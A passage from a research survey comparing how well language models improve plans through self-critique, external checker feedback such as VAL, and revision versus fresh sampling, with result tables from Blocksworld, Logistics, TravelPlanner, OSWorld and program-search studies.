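The paper prints one run in full. Blocks 4, 1, 2 and 5 are stacked in that order from the bottom, and block 3 stands beside them. The goal is to have block 2 on block 5 and block 3 on block 2, with block 1 still on block 4. In its first plan, Gemini tried to pick up block 2 while block 3 was on top of it. In its second, it tried to lift block 3 from under block 5. Its third plan reached the goal after six actions but then continued, and Gemini tried to pick up block 1 from the table when that block was on block 4.

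Gemini caught all three errors. Its fourth plan lifted block 1 off block 4 and put it straight back, which is legal but pointless. Gemini approved this plan, which has eight actions although six would be enough. The final critique at one point listed block 3 as both clear and not clear, but its verdict was right.

On 600 Blocksworld puzzles with three to five blocks, a single plan was right 49.8% of the time and the loop's final plan was right 85.5% of the time. When the model wrote five critiques of each plan and took the majority verdict, the loop's figure rose to 89.3%. When VAL judged the plans instead, it was 91.5%. The table shows the results without voting for these puzzles and other sets. The last column is the gain from self-critique divided by the gain from VAL.

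| Puzzle set | One plan | Self-critique | VAL as judge | Share of VAL's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% | 86% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% | 86% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
| Mini-grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% | 79% |
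| Mini-grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |

In Logistics, the solver delivers packages by truck and plane, and in Mini-grid a robot finds keys and moves between rooms. On the hard Mini-grid puzzles, the 3.8-point gain is too small to distinguish from chance, because each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points. On the hard Logistics set, the loop still failed on two thirds of the puzzles.

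Mistaken verdicts explain only part of these failures. Even with VAL judging its plans, Gemini solved 38.8% of the hard Logistics puzzles and 37.3% of the Mystery puzzles. In most of the remaining failures there, the model could not write a valid plan in ten further tries, and a better critic would not have changed that. Mini-grid's long descriptions were an additional problem, because the loop stops early if the accumulated plans and critiques exceed the prompt length limit.

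Much of the improvement on Blocksworld, Logistics and Mini-grid came in the first round of critique and revision. Accuracy kept rising after that, but more slowly. Someone with a small budget could therefore stop after two or three rounds and keep most of the benefit, at least on puzzles like these.

### Why the two groups disagree

On ordinary Blocksworld, the two groups got similar results when VAL judged the plans, with GPT-4 reaching 88% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 91.5%. When each model judged its own plans, GPT-4 reached 55% and Gemini 85.5%. This larger gap therefore comes mainly from how well each model judged its plans.

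Bohnet and colleagues tested how much the critique prompt matters by removing parts of it. They used 1,000 puzzles with three to seven blocks, and the model's first plan was right on 55–56% of them with every version of the prompt. In each row of the table, the prompt is the one from the row above with something more removed.

| Critique prompt | Right after the last round | Model calls per puzzle |
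|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| Without the rules of the puzzle | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| Also without the three numbered checking steps | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| Also without the order to verify each action | 57.5% | 3.4 |

With the shortest prompt, which only asked the model to verify the plan by reasoning step by step, the loop achieved almost nothing. Removing the three numbered steps (find the preconditions, check them, write out the new state) produced the largest drop, 10.4 points of the 22-point difference. The last deletion, which removed the instruction to verify each action, accounts for only 6.5 points.

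The model used fewer calls with the shorter prompts, presumably because it approved plans sooner, including many wrong ones. GPT-4 behaved similarly in 2023, when Valmeekam and colleagues gave it the rules of the puzzle but let it choose the form of its feedback.

With example critiques in the prompt, accuracy was 79.7% with a single critique per plan, 84.5% with two votes and 84.6% with five. A tie counted as a rejection, so with two votes a plan passed only if both critiques approved it. This stricter standard is useful for Gemini, which rarely rejected a right plan but often approved a wrong one. It would have made matters worse for GPT-4 on graph colouring, where the model rejected almost everything.

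The most direct test of the prompt explanation is in an appendix by Bohnet and colleagues. They ran Gemini 1.5 Pro on puzzles with three to five blocks, using the critique templates of Stechly and colleagues but with one example plan instead of 16. With the puzzles in English, self-critique raised accuracy from 18.5% to 19.2%, or from 20.3% to 29.7% when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. With the puzzles in PDDL, accuracy rose from 40.3% to 47.3% without step-by-step reasoning and from 39.2% to 65.0% with it. The gain ranged from about 1 to 26 points depending on the notation and the prompt, so a failure of self-critique under one prompt is weak evidence that a model cannot do it.

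Sixteen example plans improved Gemini's first plans and may have helped it write better revisions. The gain was 26 points with one example and 36 in the main experiment, but the critique prompts also differed, so it is hard to tell how much the examples contributed. Accuracy was almost the same with eight example critiques (79.7%) as with none (79.5%). This small difference answers a possible objection to calling the method intrinsic, which is that the researchers had used a formal checker to select the example critiques.

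The results also depend on the model. With the full instructions, GPT-4o rose from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5%, so the method also helps models other than Gemini. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, gained nothing on Blocksworld and only a little on Logistics. With the templates of Stechly and colleagues, Gemini gained less than a point in English, while GPT-4 had gained 15 points in their experiment. The prompt explains much of the dispute but not this difference.

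The DeepMind experiment probably makes self-critique look better than it is, because the planning prompt allowed the model to write only the plan, while the critique prompt required it to work through every action and state. The experiment therefore partly compares answering without written working to answering with room to reason at length, which recalls the complaint by Huang and colleagues about weak first prompts. It would be useful to know how well Gemini plans when it can write out each state as it goes. However, extra reasoning alone cannot explain the gains, because the shortest critique prompt also included an instruction to reason and produced almost no improvement.

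### Evidence from newer models

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show the importance of that first prompt in *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning*. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small 2026 model, on 480 puzzles of eight kinds. The model solved one puzzle (0.2%) when it had to give a plan directly, 32.9% with step-by-step reasoning, and 34.8% with self-critique, which used three outputs per puzzle. Nearly all of self-critique's improvement over the direct answer therefore came from reasoning before planning. Taking the most common of three separately reasoned plans raised the figure to 45.8%.

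Self-critique lowered Qwen's success rate on the 60 Blocksworld puzzles in this set from 18.3% to 13.3%, a difference of three puzzles. Liu and colleagues used the general Self-Refine method, so the experiment does not show what the same model could do with the more detailed checking procedure.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) also reports discouraging results, although it tested older models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each). On 40 solvable tasks, Self-Refine never beat a direct answer by more than 5 points, and it used about five times as many tokens. However, the researchers allowed the critique to report only mechanical faults, such as unknown names and bad formatting. About 89% of the failed plans across the prompting methods contained an action whose preconditions did not hold,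 an error that these critiques could not report.

In a second experiment in the paper, the model carried out its plan one action at a time, and a critic, which was a separate call to the same model, could veto each action beforehand. A run ended if the model took an action with unmet preconditions, which happened in 67% of runs on solvable tasks without the critic and 66% with it. Because each veto used up a call, the share of runs that exhausted their budget rose from 0.6% to 15.0%. None of the four models solved more tasks with the critic.

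With 40 tasks per model, this experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the vetoes barely changed the number of invalid actions. The critic had to judge each action from the history of the run, and the acting model rarely used the tool that would have supplied the current state. In the DeepMind loop, by contrast, the critic had to write out the state after each action before going on to the next.

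In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) built PyPDDLEngine, a simulator that works out the states so that the model doesn't have to. The model can try one action, see the resulting state and start again if it seems to be making no progress. With a limit of three minutes per puzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 68 of 102 Blocksworld puzzles (66.7%) using the simulator. It solved 65 (63.7%) by writing complete plans without it.

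The simulator runs used about 255,000 tokens per solved puzzle, 5.7 times the 45,000 used with complete plans. They solved three more puzzles and used about 14.4 million more tokens in total.

Göbel and colleagues ran each method only once per puzzle, so the simulator runs' lead of three puzzles is too small to show a real advantage, and a second run could easily reverse it. Complete plans succeeded on at least four puzzles that the simulator runs missed, so the simulator runs succeeded on at least seven that the complete plans missed.

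Göbel and colleagues attribute the small gain to the model having to assess its own progress. The simulator confirmed that an action was possible and reported when the goal was reached, but it didn't indicate whether the model was getting closer. In six runs the model gave up because it judged the puzzle unsolvable. The same model solved four of those puzzles when writing complete plans.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison was also demanding. In the runs without the simulator, a checker tested each complete plan, and the model started again from scratch after each invalid one until time ran out. It typically needed two attempts on the puzzles it solved this way. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using outside information, and provides less evidence on whether self-critique is better than a single unchecked plan.

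Self-correction has shown more encouraging results on satisfiability problems, which are not planning tasks but have equally explicit rules. The solver has to set each variable to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula holds. It can check an answer clause by clause, much as it would check a plan action by action. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on these problems, and all five did better after one self-correction. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%.

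Calculations from the published figures show that Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired about 73% of its wrong answers on satisfiability and damaged none of its right ones. On a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, it repaired about 20% and damaged about 38%. The contrast may be partly because the reasoning questions were harder and the model wrote a separate critique only for those. Even so, it supports the view that self-critique works best when the model can compare its answer with stated rules. The model can do this for formal puzzles and for parts of an itinerary, such as the dates and the list of direct flights, but it has no stated rules for judging whether a trip would be enjoyable.

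### What remains to be tested

Newer models are much better than GPT-4 at verifying plans. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, asked two models whether plans from PlanBench were valid. GPT-4o answered correctly 80.4% of the time. It approved few invalid plans but rejected about a third of the valid ones. GPT-5, at a low reasoning setting, answered correctly 99.6% of the time. The test did not include revising plans, but on short puzzles a verifier this accurate would perform almost as well as VAL.

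However, strong models now leave the fewest errors to repair on those short puzzles. Disguised names, which reduced GPT-4's score on Mystery Blocksworld to 4%, are also less of an obstacle now. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 formal puzzles in the ordinary version and 231 with disguised names.

Reasoning models also review their work before answering, so a separate critique may repeat that review. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that, on mathematics problems, such models produced between 17% and 48% of their tokens after first reaching a candidate answer. This reflection raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. If planning is similar, a further round of self-critique would have to find errors that remained after the same model's first review.

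Long plans leave more room for improvement. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the 2026 model Kimi-K2.5 solved 99.4% of the easy puzzles in a single answer but only 78.8% of the hard ones, whose reference plans had more than about 80 actions. Long plans are also harder to check. If a model judged each action correctly 99.9% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would check a 10-action plan without a mistake 99% of the time but a 200-action plan only 82% of the time.

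No published experiment seems to have had a leading 2026 reasoning model check its own long plans action by action and then revise them. Such an experiment would need to compare the results with those from the same model given longer to reason before its first answer, and with those from revision using an exact checker in place of the model's own checks.

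## Feedback from an outside checker

A checker's verdict determines when a refinement loop can stop. Anything else the checker reports, such as the rule a plan breaks or the action that fails, can go into the prompt for the next plan. Whether this detail helps seems to depend on how much of it the model could have worked out from the task alone.

### From error message to corrected plan

| What the checker returns | Example | What the loop does with it |
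|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | The plan is invalid | Stops, or asks for another plan |
| Score | −2 for two broken constraints | Chooses which earlier plans to show the model |
| Broken constraint | The room requires a stay of two nights | Prints the message below the plan |
| Failing action | The second action is impossible because the hand is empty | Prints the action and its unmet precondition |
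| Valid alternatives | The actions that are possible at that point | Adds the list to the prompt |

Mind Evolution uses both scores and messages. The program is more likely to show the model high-scoring plans, and it prints the checker's messages below each one. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the model planned a three-day trip to Atlanta with nowhere to sleep on the second night. The checker reported this and noted that the room for the first night required a stay of at least two nights. It then suggested staying longer, changing the order of the cities or choosing another room, even a more expensive one. The researchers wrote this advice into the checker, so the "textual feedback" in their experiments includes hints for fixing a plan as well as error reports.

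In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) compared several versions of the same error message using 50 small text-adventure games. A model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and the game ran it and reported any impossible commands. The model had four tries per game.

In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. The most basic error message was only that "command 1" was not admissible (the program counts from 0). A more detailed one added the location of the error and the rejected command, "open chest". The most detailed one also listed up to 12 commands that were then possible, including one for taking the spork from the chest. After receiving the most detailed message, the model examined the chest instead of opening it, copied the listed command for taking the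 spork, and won.

| Feedback after a failed plan | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare error | 28% | 16% |
| Location and rejected command | 36% | 18% |
| Also valid alternatives, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| Also valid alternatives, in labelled fields | 72% | 58% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the list of alternatives, and its format hardly mattered. When Qwen received only the error, 35 of its 36 losses ended in an impossible command, compared with 2 of 15 when it also received the alternatives in prose. The models seem to have learned from the list which commands the game accepts. The list may also have revealed part of the solution, because each game needed only two correct steps and the winning command could be on the list, as it was for the spork. A list of possible first moves would help much less with a 50-action plan.

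On a subset of 15 games, more tries did not make up for feedback that gave only the bare error. Qwen solved four games and Llama two, whether they had four, six or eight tries. Ray and Goyal did not test fresh draws. In their main runs the models always chose the most probable next word, so a fresh draw would have repeated the first plan. When they added some randomness on 20 games, Qwen still solved 14 to 16 with labelled alternatives and only 5 or 6 with the bare error.

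### Rules that only feedback reveals

Detail does not always help this much. When Valmeekam and colleagues varied how much VAL reported to GPT-4 about its Blocksworld errors in 2023, it made little difference. On TravelPlanner, by contrast, Lee and colleagues found a large effect when they added parts of Mind Evolution one at a time, using Gemini 1.5 Flash:

| Parts in use | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
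| Scores only | 46.1% |
| Also a critic step before each rewrite | 71.1% |
| Also task-specific questions and strategies for the critic | 76.1% |
| Also the checker's messages | 91.1% |

The critic's gain of 25 points was measured without the checker's messages, which the critic interprets in the full system. Here the critic had to find the faults itself, while the checker only scored the plans and stopped the search. The result is therefore closer to evidence for self-critique, with a reliable score that limits the effect of its mistakes. How much the critic adds when the messages are present is unknown, because no row of the table has messages without a critic.

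The figure in the first row is also lower than the 55.6% that best-of-N achieved with the same limit on candidates. On this task, revising plans without a critic or messages was worse than writing new ones.

The results on Blocksworld and TravelPlanner probably differ partly because a Blocksworld prompt states every rule. GPT-4 could in principle deduce anything an error message contains, though the message may save it some work. TravelPlanner also has rules that the request doesn't state. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is why best-of-N did so badly there, since it generates each plan without using the errors found in earlier ones. Consistent with this, best-of-N did slightly better than their revision chains on Natural Plan's trips, where the request gives the constraints.

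The explanation is plausible but needs a more direct test, because the two studies also used different models and very different budgets. Researchers could put all the hidden rules into the first prompt and see how much of the benefit of feedback remains.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran a similar test on OSWorld, a set of tasks that a model does by operating a desktop computer. They rewrote the instructions to state what the evaluation program would check. Separately, they kept the original instructions and allowed up to five retries, with either a bare pass-or-fail verdict or targeted feedback. The targeted feedback came from a model playing the user, which received the failed run and information from the evaluation and explained what was missing.

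| Average success rate | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, one run | 57.6% | 70.2% | 50.8% |
| Clarified instructions, one run | 68.1% | 73.1% | 55.5% |
| Retries with pass or fail | 64.5% | 73.2% | 62.3% |
| Retries with targeted feedback | 73.0% | 77.4% | 72.7% |

For GPT-5 and Claude, a single run with clear instructions did about as well as, or better than, several retries with only a verdict. Feedback evidently supplies some information that the instructions should have contained. Targeted feedback still did best for all three models, perhaps because some ambiguities only become apparent during a run.

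A model that learns hidden rules from feedback can learn a wrong rule and then reject good plans because of it. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) proposes TRACE, a method that tests each rule before adopting it. For example, if a user's complaint suggests that they want films from the 1990s, TRACE makes several recommendations that fit this guess and adopts the rule only if none of the feedback contradicts it.

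TRACE found an acceptable recommendation list 73% of the time with a limit of 20 lists per task, and 86% of the time with a limit of 60. The best ordinary refinement loops reached 42% and 48% with the same feedback. Best-of-N reached 17% and 21%, even with a perfect judge to pick the best list. Best-of-N does badly here, as on TravelPlanner, because the model gets no feedback about what the user wants. TRACE's lead over the other loops is harder to interpret, because on a task like this it can apply its rules by filtering a catalogue, while the other loops relied on Qwen3-4B, a very small model, to apply them.

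Testing rules before adopting them was especially useful when the extracted rules were unreliable. When the researchers replaced half of the rules with wrong ones, TRACE succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 8% for the best version that adopted each rule immediately.

They also tried TRACE on 50 TravelPlanner requests. It adopted all the traveller's requirements in 84% of cases with Qwen3-4B and 86% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger 2026 model. The final itineraries passed every check in 16% of cases with Qwen and 90% with DeepSeek. The candidate rules were requirements the traveller had stated, so this is weak evidence about learning hidden ones. It does suggest that a small model can have the right list of requirements and still fail to write a plan that meets them.

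### Loops with symbolic checkers

Formal puzzles have no hidden rules, so feedback can only help the model apply the rules it already has. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning*, built a checker that returns three reports. The first lists badly formed actions and names. The second comes from VAL and covers whether the plan can run. The third comes from a program that estimates the plan's goal from its actions and reports any mismatch with the real goal. The model can revise its plan up to five times.

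On Blocksworld, GPT-4o rose from 35.5% to 69.5% with this feedback. The 34-point gain probably overstates the feedback's effect. In a second Blocksworld experiment, GPT-4o started at 53.3% and rose to 55.0% when the puzzle was described in ordinary language. Feedback then added 14.5 points, bringing it to the same 69.5%. The paper does not explain why the two starting figures differ. It also adds all three reports at once, so its results cannot show whether guessing the goal contributes anything beyond VAL.

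With a gain of 14.5 points, GPT-4o repaired about a third of its wrong plans in up to five revisions. Generating five new plans per puzzle and checking them with VAL might have solved as many, but there is no such comparison. On Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4o went from 0% to only 3.8%, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 went from 43.3% to 65.5%. Accurate error reports were of little use to GPT-4o because it could not plan with the disguised names.

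In the experiments, some revisions also broke valid plans. When the loop stopped at the first valid plan, 71.3% of final plans were valid and 50.7% were as short as possible. When it continued until it found a shortest plan, the share of shortest plans rose to 54.7%, but these broken plans lowered the share of valid plans to 63.2%. A loop that kept the best plan so far would have avoided this drop.

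Liu and colleagues published a more specialised loop, LLM-GRCR, in November 2026. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B to write plans and another to repair them. After VAL finds an error, their checker works out its cause. Suppose a plan stacks block 1 on block 2 before picking up block 1. VAL finds that the first action fails because the solver isn't holding block 1. The checker then finds the later action that would supply this condition, and reports that the two actions are in the wrong order. The repair model swaps them and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged. The checker can also report that no action supplies a condition, or that some action undoes it too early.

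The table shows results on the same 480 puzzles used to test self-critique. The last two columns are calculated from the published success rates.

| Plans | Solved | Newly solved | Share of remaining failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 81.67% | – | – |
| After round 1 | 85.21% | 17 | 19% |
| After round 2 | 88.33% | 15 | 21% |
| After round 3 | 90.83% | 12 | 21% |

The number of new solutions fell each round, but the repair rate stayed at about one in five. The two-rate model predicts this pattern when the repair rate is fixed and the checker prevents damage. The steady rate is a little surprising, since one would expect the easiest errors to be fixed first, leaving harder ones. At the same rate, a fourth round would have solved about nine more puzzles, so the three-round budget probably ended the loop while it was still useful.

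The gains were larger on hard puzzles, though after three rounds the system still solved 82.5% of them, compared with 96.25% of easy puzzles and 93.75% of medium ones. Three of the eight puzzle types (Grippers, Logistics and Miconic) accounted for 31 of the 44 repairs. Ferry, Fridge and Satellite, where the first plans were already right at least 95% of the time, had one repair each.

Liu and colleagues compared these small repairs with rewriting the whole plan after similar feedback. Rewriting did better in the first round but soon levelled off. After three rounds, small repairs had gained 9.16 points, rewriting the plan had gained 6.66, and rewriting both the plan and the model's reasoning had gained 7.29. The lead over the better rewriting method is only nine puzzles, but it fits the earlier point that rewriting a long plan easily damages it. *SAGE* (2026) proposes a similar design for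 agents that carry out tasks. A hand-written checker inspects the plan before it runs, and the model rewrites only the remaining part of the sub-goal that failed.

The model rewrote each plan after seeing the failed plan and the feedback. The experiment lacks a comparison with three more plans generated by the same trained planner without that information, each checked by VAL. A planner that already solves 82% of puzzles might well solve some of the rest on a second or third try. The rise to 90.83% is good evidence that the loop works, but not that the checker's diagnosis caused the improvement.

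*Seeing Is Not Planning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did include fresh attempts. In its benchmark, Railbound-Bench, a model lays track on a board so that every railway car reaches the engine in the right order. A simulator moves all the cars at once. If the layout fails, the model sees up to three images of the run, ending at the failure, and submits a new layout.

One study tested GPT-6.1 Terra, a 2026 model, on 180 puzzles with three runs each. Of 417 first revisions, 175 (42%) removed the fault the model had seen. Of those, only 43 (10% of all first revisions) solved the puzzle, and the other 132 failed somewhere else. Fresh attempts avoided the original fault only about two fifths as often, so the feedback clearly influenced the revisions. But with an equal budget of 40,000 tokens, revising with feedback did no better than making fresh attempts.

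The cars share the same track, so moving a piece to keep one car on the rails can derail another. Removing a fault is therefore a poor measure of progress on tasks whose parts depend heavily on each other. A wrong hotel in an itinerary is usually easier to replace because less of the plan depends on it.

Stronger models gained more from repeated attempts. On 200 harder puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 30.5% at the first attempt and 59.5% within five, while GPT-6.1 Terra rose only from 0.5% to 5.5%. The comparison with fresh attempts used only Terra, so it is unclear how much of Sol's improvement came from the images rather than from having five attempts.

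### When models fail to use correct feedback

Models fail to correct some errors even when the feedback is nearly perfect. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, and three Llama models on questions with known answers. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini used the correct answer, and a worked solution if there was one, to explain the mistake without revealing the answer. The models could try again up to ten times.

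Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then slowed and levelled off below what the models would have reached by using all the sound feedback. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best models remained 15–25% short of that. More detailed feedback helped. After ten rounds, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME when given explanations, but 46.7% when told only that its answers were wrong.

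Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the questions that the two versions of Claude never got right. Depending on the task and version, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude failed to use it. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample.

"Resistance" may be a misleading name for some of these failures. No model exceeded 20% on multiplication with deliberately unfamiliar rules, probably because explaining an error did not enable the model to do the calculation. Other failures do look like resistance. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two options, even though they could have eliminated each option that the feedback ruled out.

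The researchers found no clear reason why some errors persisted. Neither the model's confidence in its first answer, the familiarity of the subject nor the number of reasoning steps explained it, and different models kept failing on different questions. Making the answers more random had little effect on its own. Generating 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed worked better, although accuracy still fell short of the target. A planning loop could likewise reject any plan it has already tried, without calling the checker again.

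A failed action in the prompt can even make a model more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measures this in small models with a quantity called corrective gain:

G = log P(failed action, before the attempt) − log P(same action, after seeing it fail)

G is positive when the failure has made the action less likely, as intended, and negative when it has made the model more likely to repeat its mistake. The paper separates two opposing effects. The error message makes the action less likely, but the action's words are now in the prompt, and language models tend to copy text from their prompts. This is a reason to be careful about filling a prompt with failed plans, especially for small models.

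Feedback can still be especially useful to small models, because they find fewer problems without it. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models revised answers with deliberately introduced faults. The smaller model fixed 77.9% of the faults with feedback and 42.7% without it, while the larger model fixed 95.6% with feedback and 86.3% without it. The study used general writing and question-answering prompts, not plans.

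Feedback written by a model may itself cause poor results. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports that richer comments from a model critic slightly improved interventions for Qwen-3-8B, but it still did no better than it did without intervention. The richer comments made MiniMax-M2.1 perform substantially worse.

The OSWorld study has a similar result for plans. After three runs of each task, a model compared the successful and failed attempts and wrote a plan for the next three runs. It then revised the plan once using the new runs. The evaluation program supplied the correct verdict on each run, but a model described what had gone right or wrong.

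| Average success rate | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarified instructions, no plan from past runs | 68.1% | 73.1% | 55.5% |
| With a plan from past runs | 71.0% | 71.3% | 56.7% |
| With the revised plan | 72.5% | 73.0% | 56.3% |

GPT-5 improved with the first plan and again with the second, and the share of tasks on which all three of its runs succeeded rose from 57.6% to 65.1%. Claude did worse with the first plan and only returned to its starting level with the second. Kimi became somewhat more consistent, but its average hardly changed.

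Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that the cause is Claude's preference for solving tasks with code. Code can change files without any visible change on the screen, so the model describing the runs may have missed what Claude did. The researchers did not test this, but their retry experiment gives it some support. In that experiment, Claude's success rate rose from 70.2% to 77.4% with targeted feedback based on the evaluation, so Claude can evidently use good feedback.

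## Revising a plan compared with drawing fresh ones at equal cost

A perfect checker stops the loop at the first correct plan, so a revision can't replace a correct plan with a wrong one. For a task that is still unsolved, if a revision and a fresh draw use the same number of steps, revising is better only if the repair rate, α, exceeds p, the chance that a fresh draw is correct.

### The condition in numbers

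Suppose a fresh draw succeeds 40% of the time and a revision repairs 30% of wrong plans. If these chances are the same for every task and independent of earlier attempts, four fresh draws solve 1 − 0.6^4 of the tasks, or 87%. One draw followed by three revisions solves 1 − 0.6 × 0.7^3, or 79%.

| Plans written | Fresh draws only | One draw, then revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 58% |
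| 3 | 78% | 71% |
| 4 | 87% | 79% |

The success rate rose from 40% to 79% with the revision loop, but drawing fresh plans would have raised it more. Someone who tested only the loop might well credit the feedback for the gain.

Real tasks are not equally hard, and this can reverse the result. If a fresh draw has an 80% chance of solving each of 50 tasks and no chance of solving another 50, it still succeeds 40% of the time on average. After one draw per task, 60 tasks would remain unsolved on average, but only 10 of them would be easier ones, so a second fresh draw would solve 8 of the 60, or 13%. A revision that repaired 30% of the 60 would now be the better choice.

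Researchers should compare the repair rate with the success rate of fresh draws on the same failed tasks. Liu and colleagues' planner, for example, repaired about a fifth of its failures in each round. Its first plans succeeded on 82% of all tasks, but fresh draws might have solved less than a fifth of the tasks it had failed.

A revision also tends to take more compute than a fresh draw, because its prompt contains at least one earlier plan and the feedback on it. If a revision takes as much compute as c fresh draws, revising is better only when α exceeds 1 − (1 − p)^c. When p is 40% and c is 2, revisions have to repair 64% of wrong plans to match fresh draws. When p is 5%, they have to repair only about 10%, or 26% if c is 6. Revisions that take a lot of compute therefore make most sense where fresh draws rarely succeed.

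Without a perfect checker, the result also depends on how each method picks its final answer. Fresh draws need a vote, a test or a judge to choose among them, while a chain of revisions can return its last plan, even if revising has made it worse.

### Early comparisons

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) made an influential comparison of revision and fresh sampling in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, using PaLM 2-S\*, a Google model, and 500 high-school competition problems. Prompting alone rarely produced useful revisions, so they trained the model to revise. They sampled 64 answers to each training question and built examples in which up to four wrong answers came before a right one. They preferred wrong answers whose text resembled the right one, so that the model would learn to edit its earlier work instead of starting again.

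The trained model's accuracy rose gradually along chains of up to 64 answers. With the same number of answers, chains did slightly better than separate draws from the same model, whether a trained scoring model or a majority vote picked the final answer. Picking from the whole chain mattered because the model turned about 38% of its right answers back into wrong ones. Its training examples had contained only wrong answers to revise, so it had never learned to keep a right one unchanged.

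Snell and colleagues got the best results on easy questions by spending the whole budget on revision, and on hard questions by combining revision with fresh draws. When they chose the combination according to difficulty, they could beat best-of-N with as few as a quarter of the answers, for example 64 instead of 256. This saving is somewhat theoretical, because they estimated each question's difficulty from 2,048 answers and did not count those answers in the comparison. They also measured the budget in answers, which leaves out the extra computation for the longer prompts in a revision chain.

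Small models without this training seem to do better by drawing fresh answers than by revising. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) notes that Self-Refine with three rounds of criticism calls the model seven times, so it should be compared with a vote over seven separate answers. With the same number of tokens, both Self-Refine and Reflexion did worse than repeated sampling in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

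*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) separates the effect of seeing a failed program from the effect of receiving feedback on it in small code-writing models. Showing a model its failed program with a placebo in place of real feedback lowered the pass rate, compared with fresh draws, by 6.1 percentage points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.9 points for one with 3 billion. Replacing the placebo with real feedback raised the pass rate by 0 to 2.6 points, and no gain was statistically significant. For a 7-billion-parameter model, reflecting on failures gave a pass rate 0.8 points higher than fresh draws, a difference that could be due to chance, and used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

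*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) reports the opposite for somewhat stronger models. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, three of four models did at least as well repairing a program with error messages as writing five separate ones. Repair also used 11% to 54% fewer tokens. Part of that saving may come from stopping early, since the repair loop made up to five attempts while the comparison counted five samples for every problem. Sampling separate programs can also stop at the first one that passes, which is partly why it used the least compute in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*.

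### Program search with equal token budgets

The most careful comparison using a recent model is in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026). It used the 40 ALE-Bench problems, which come from programming contests and have no known perfect solution, such as planning a patrol route for a camera car. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the programs, and each method could use up to 600,000 tokens per problem, or roughly four dollars' worth. The limit covered every call, including those that only wrote notes or made decisions.

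Each program ran on five public test cases, and the model had access to the results. Hidden cases determined the final score, so the public tests were a useful but imperfect check. The table gives average scores over three runs, on the contests' points scale.

| Method | How it spends the budget | Programs tested per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Writes every program from the problem statement | 96 | 1,426 |
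| ShinkaEvolve | Keeps an archive and shows the model several programs from it | 27 | 1,402 |
| AIDE | Builds a tree of programs and extends the best one | 47 | 1,429 |
| Sequential refinement | Revises in a single chain | 36 | 1,458 |
| Independent refinement | Starts again from the statement after every six programs | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve | Starts most later attempts from the best program so far | 41 | 1,542 |

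FlashEvolve, the researchers' own method, also stops stalled attempts and sometimes asks for a different algorithm. It beat best-of-N by 116 points and ShinkaEvolve by 140. Independent refinement beat the same two methods by 133 and 158 points, respectively. All four differences were statistically significant.

Best-of-N used about 6,000 tokens per program and independent refinement about 11,000. A token budget that produced 96 fresh programs therefore produced only 54 when most were revisions, but the revisions improved enough to make up for the smaller number. The archive method used about 22,000 tokens per program because stored programs filled almost half of each prompt. Its token use was only part of the problem, since in an earlier round of tests Xu and colleagues gave it twice the tokens, which let it test more programs than FlashEvolve, and it still scored 108 points lower.

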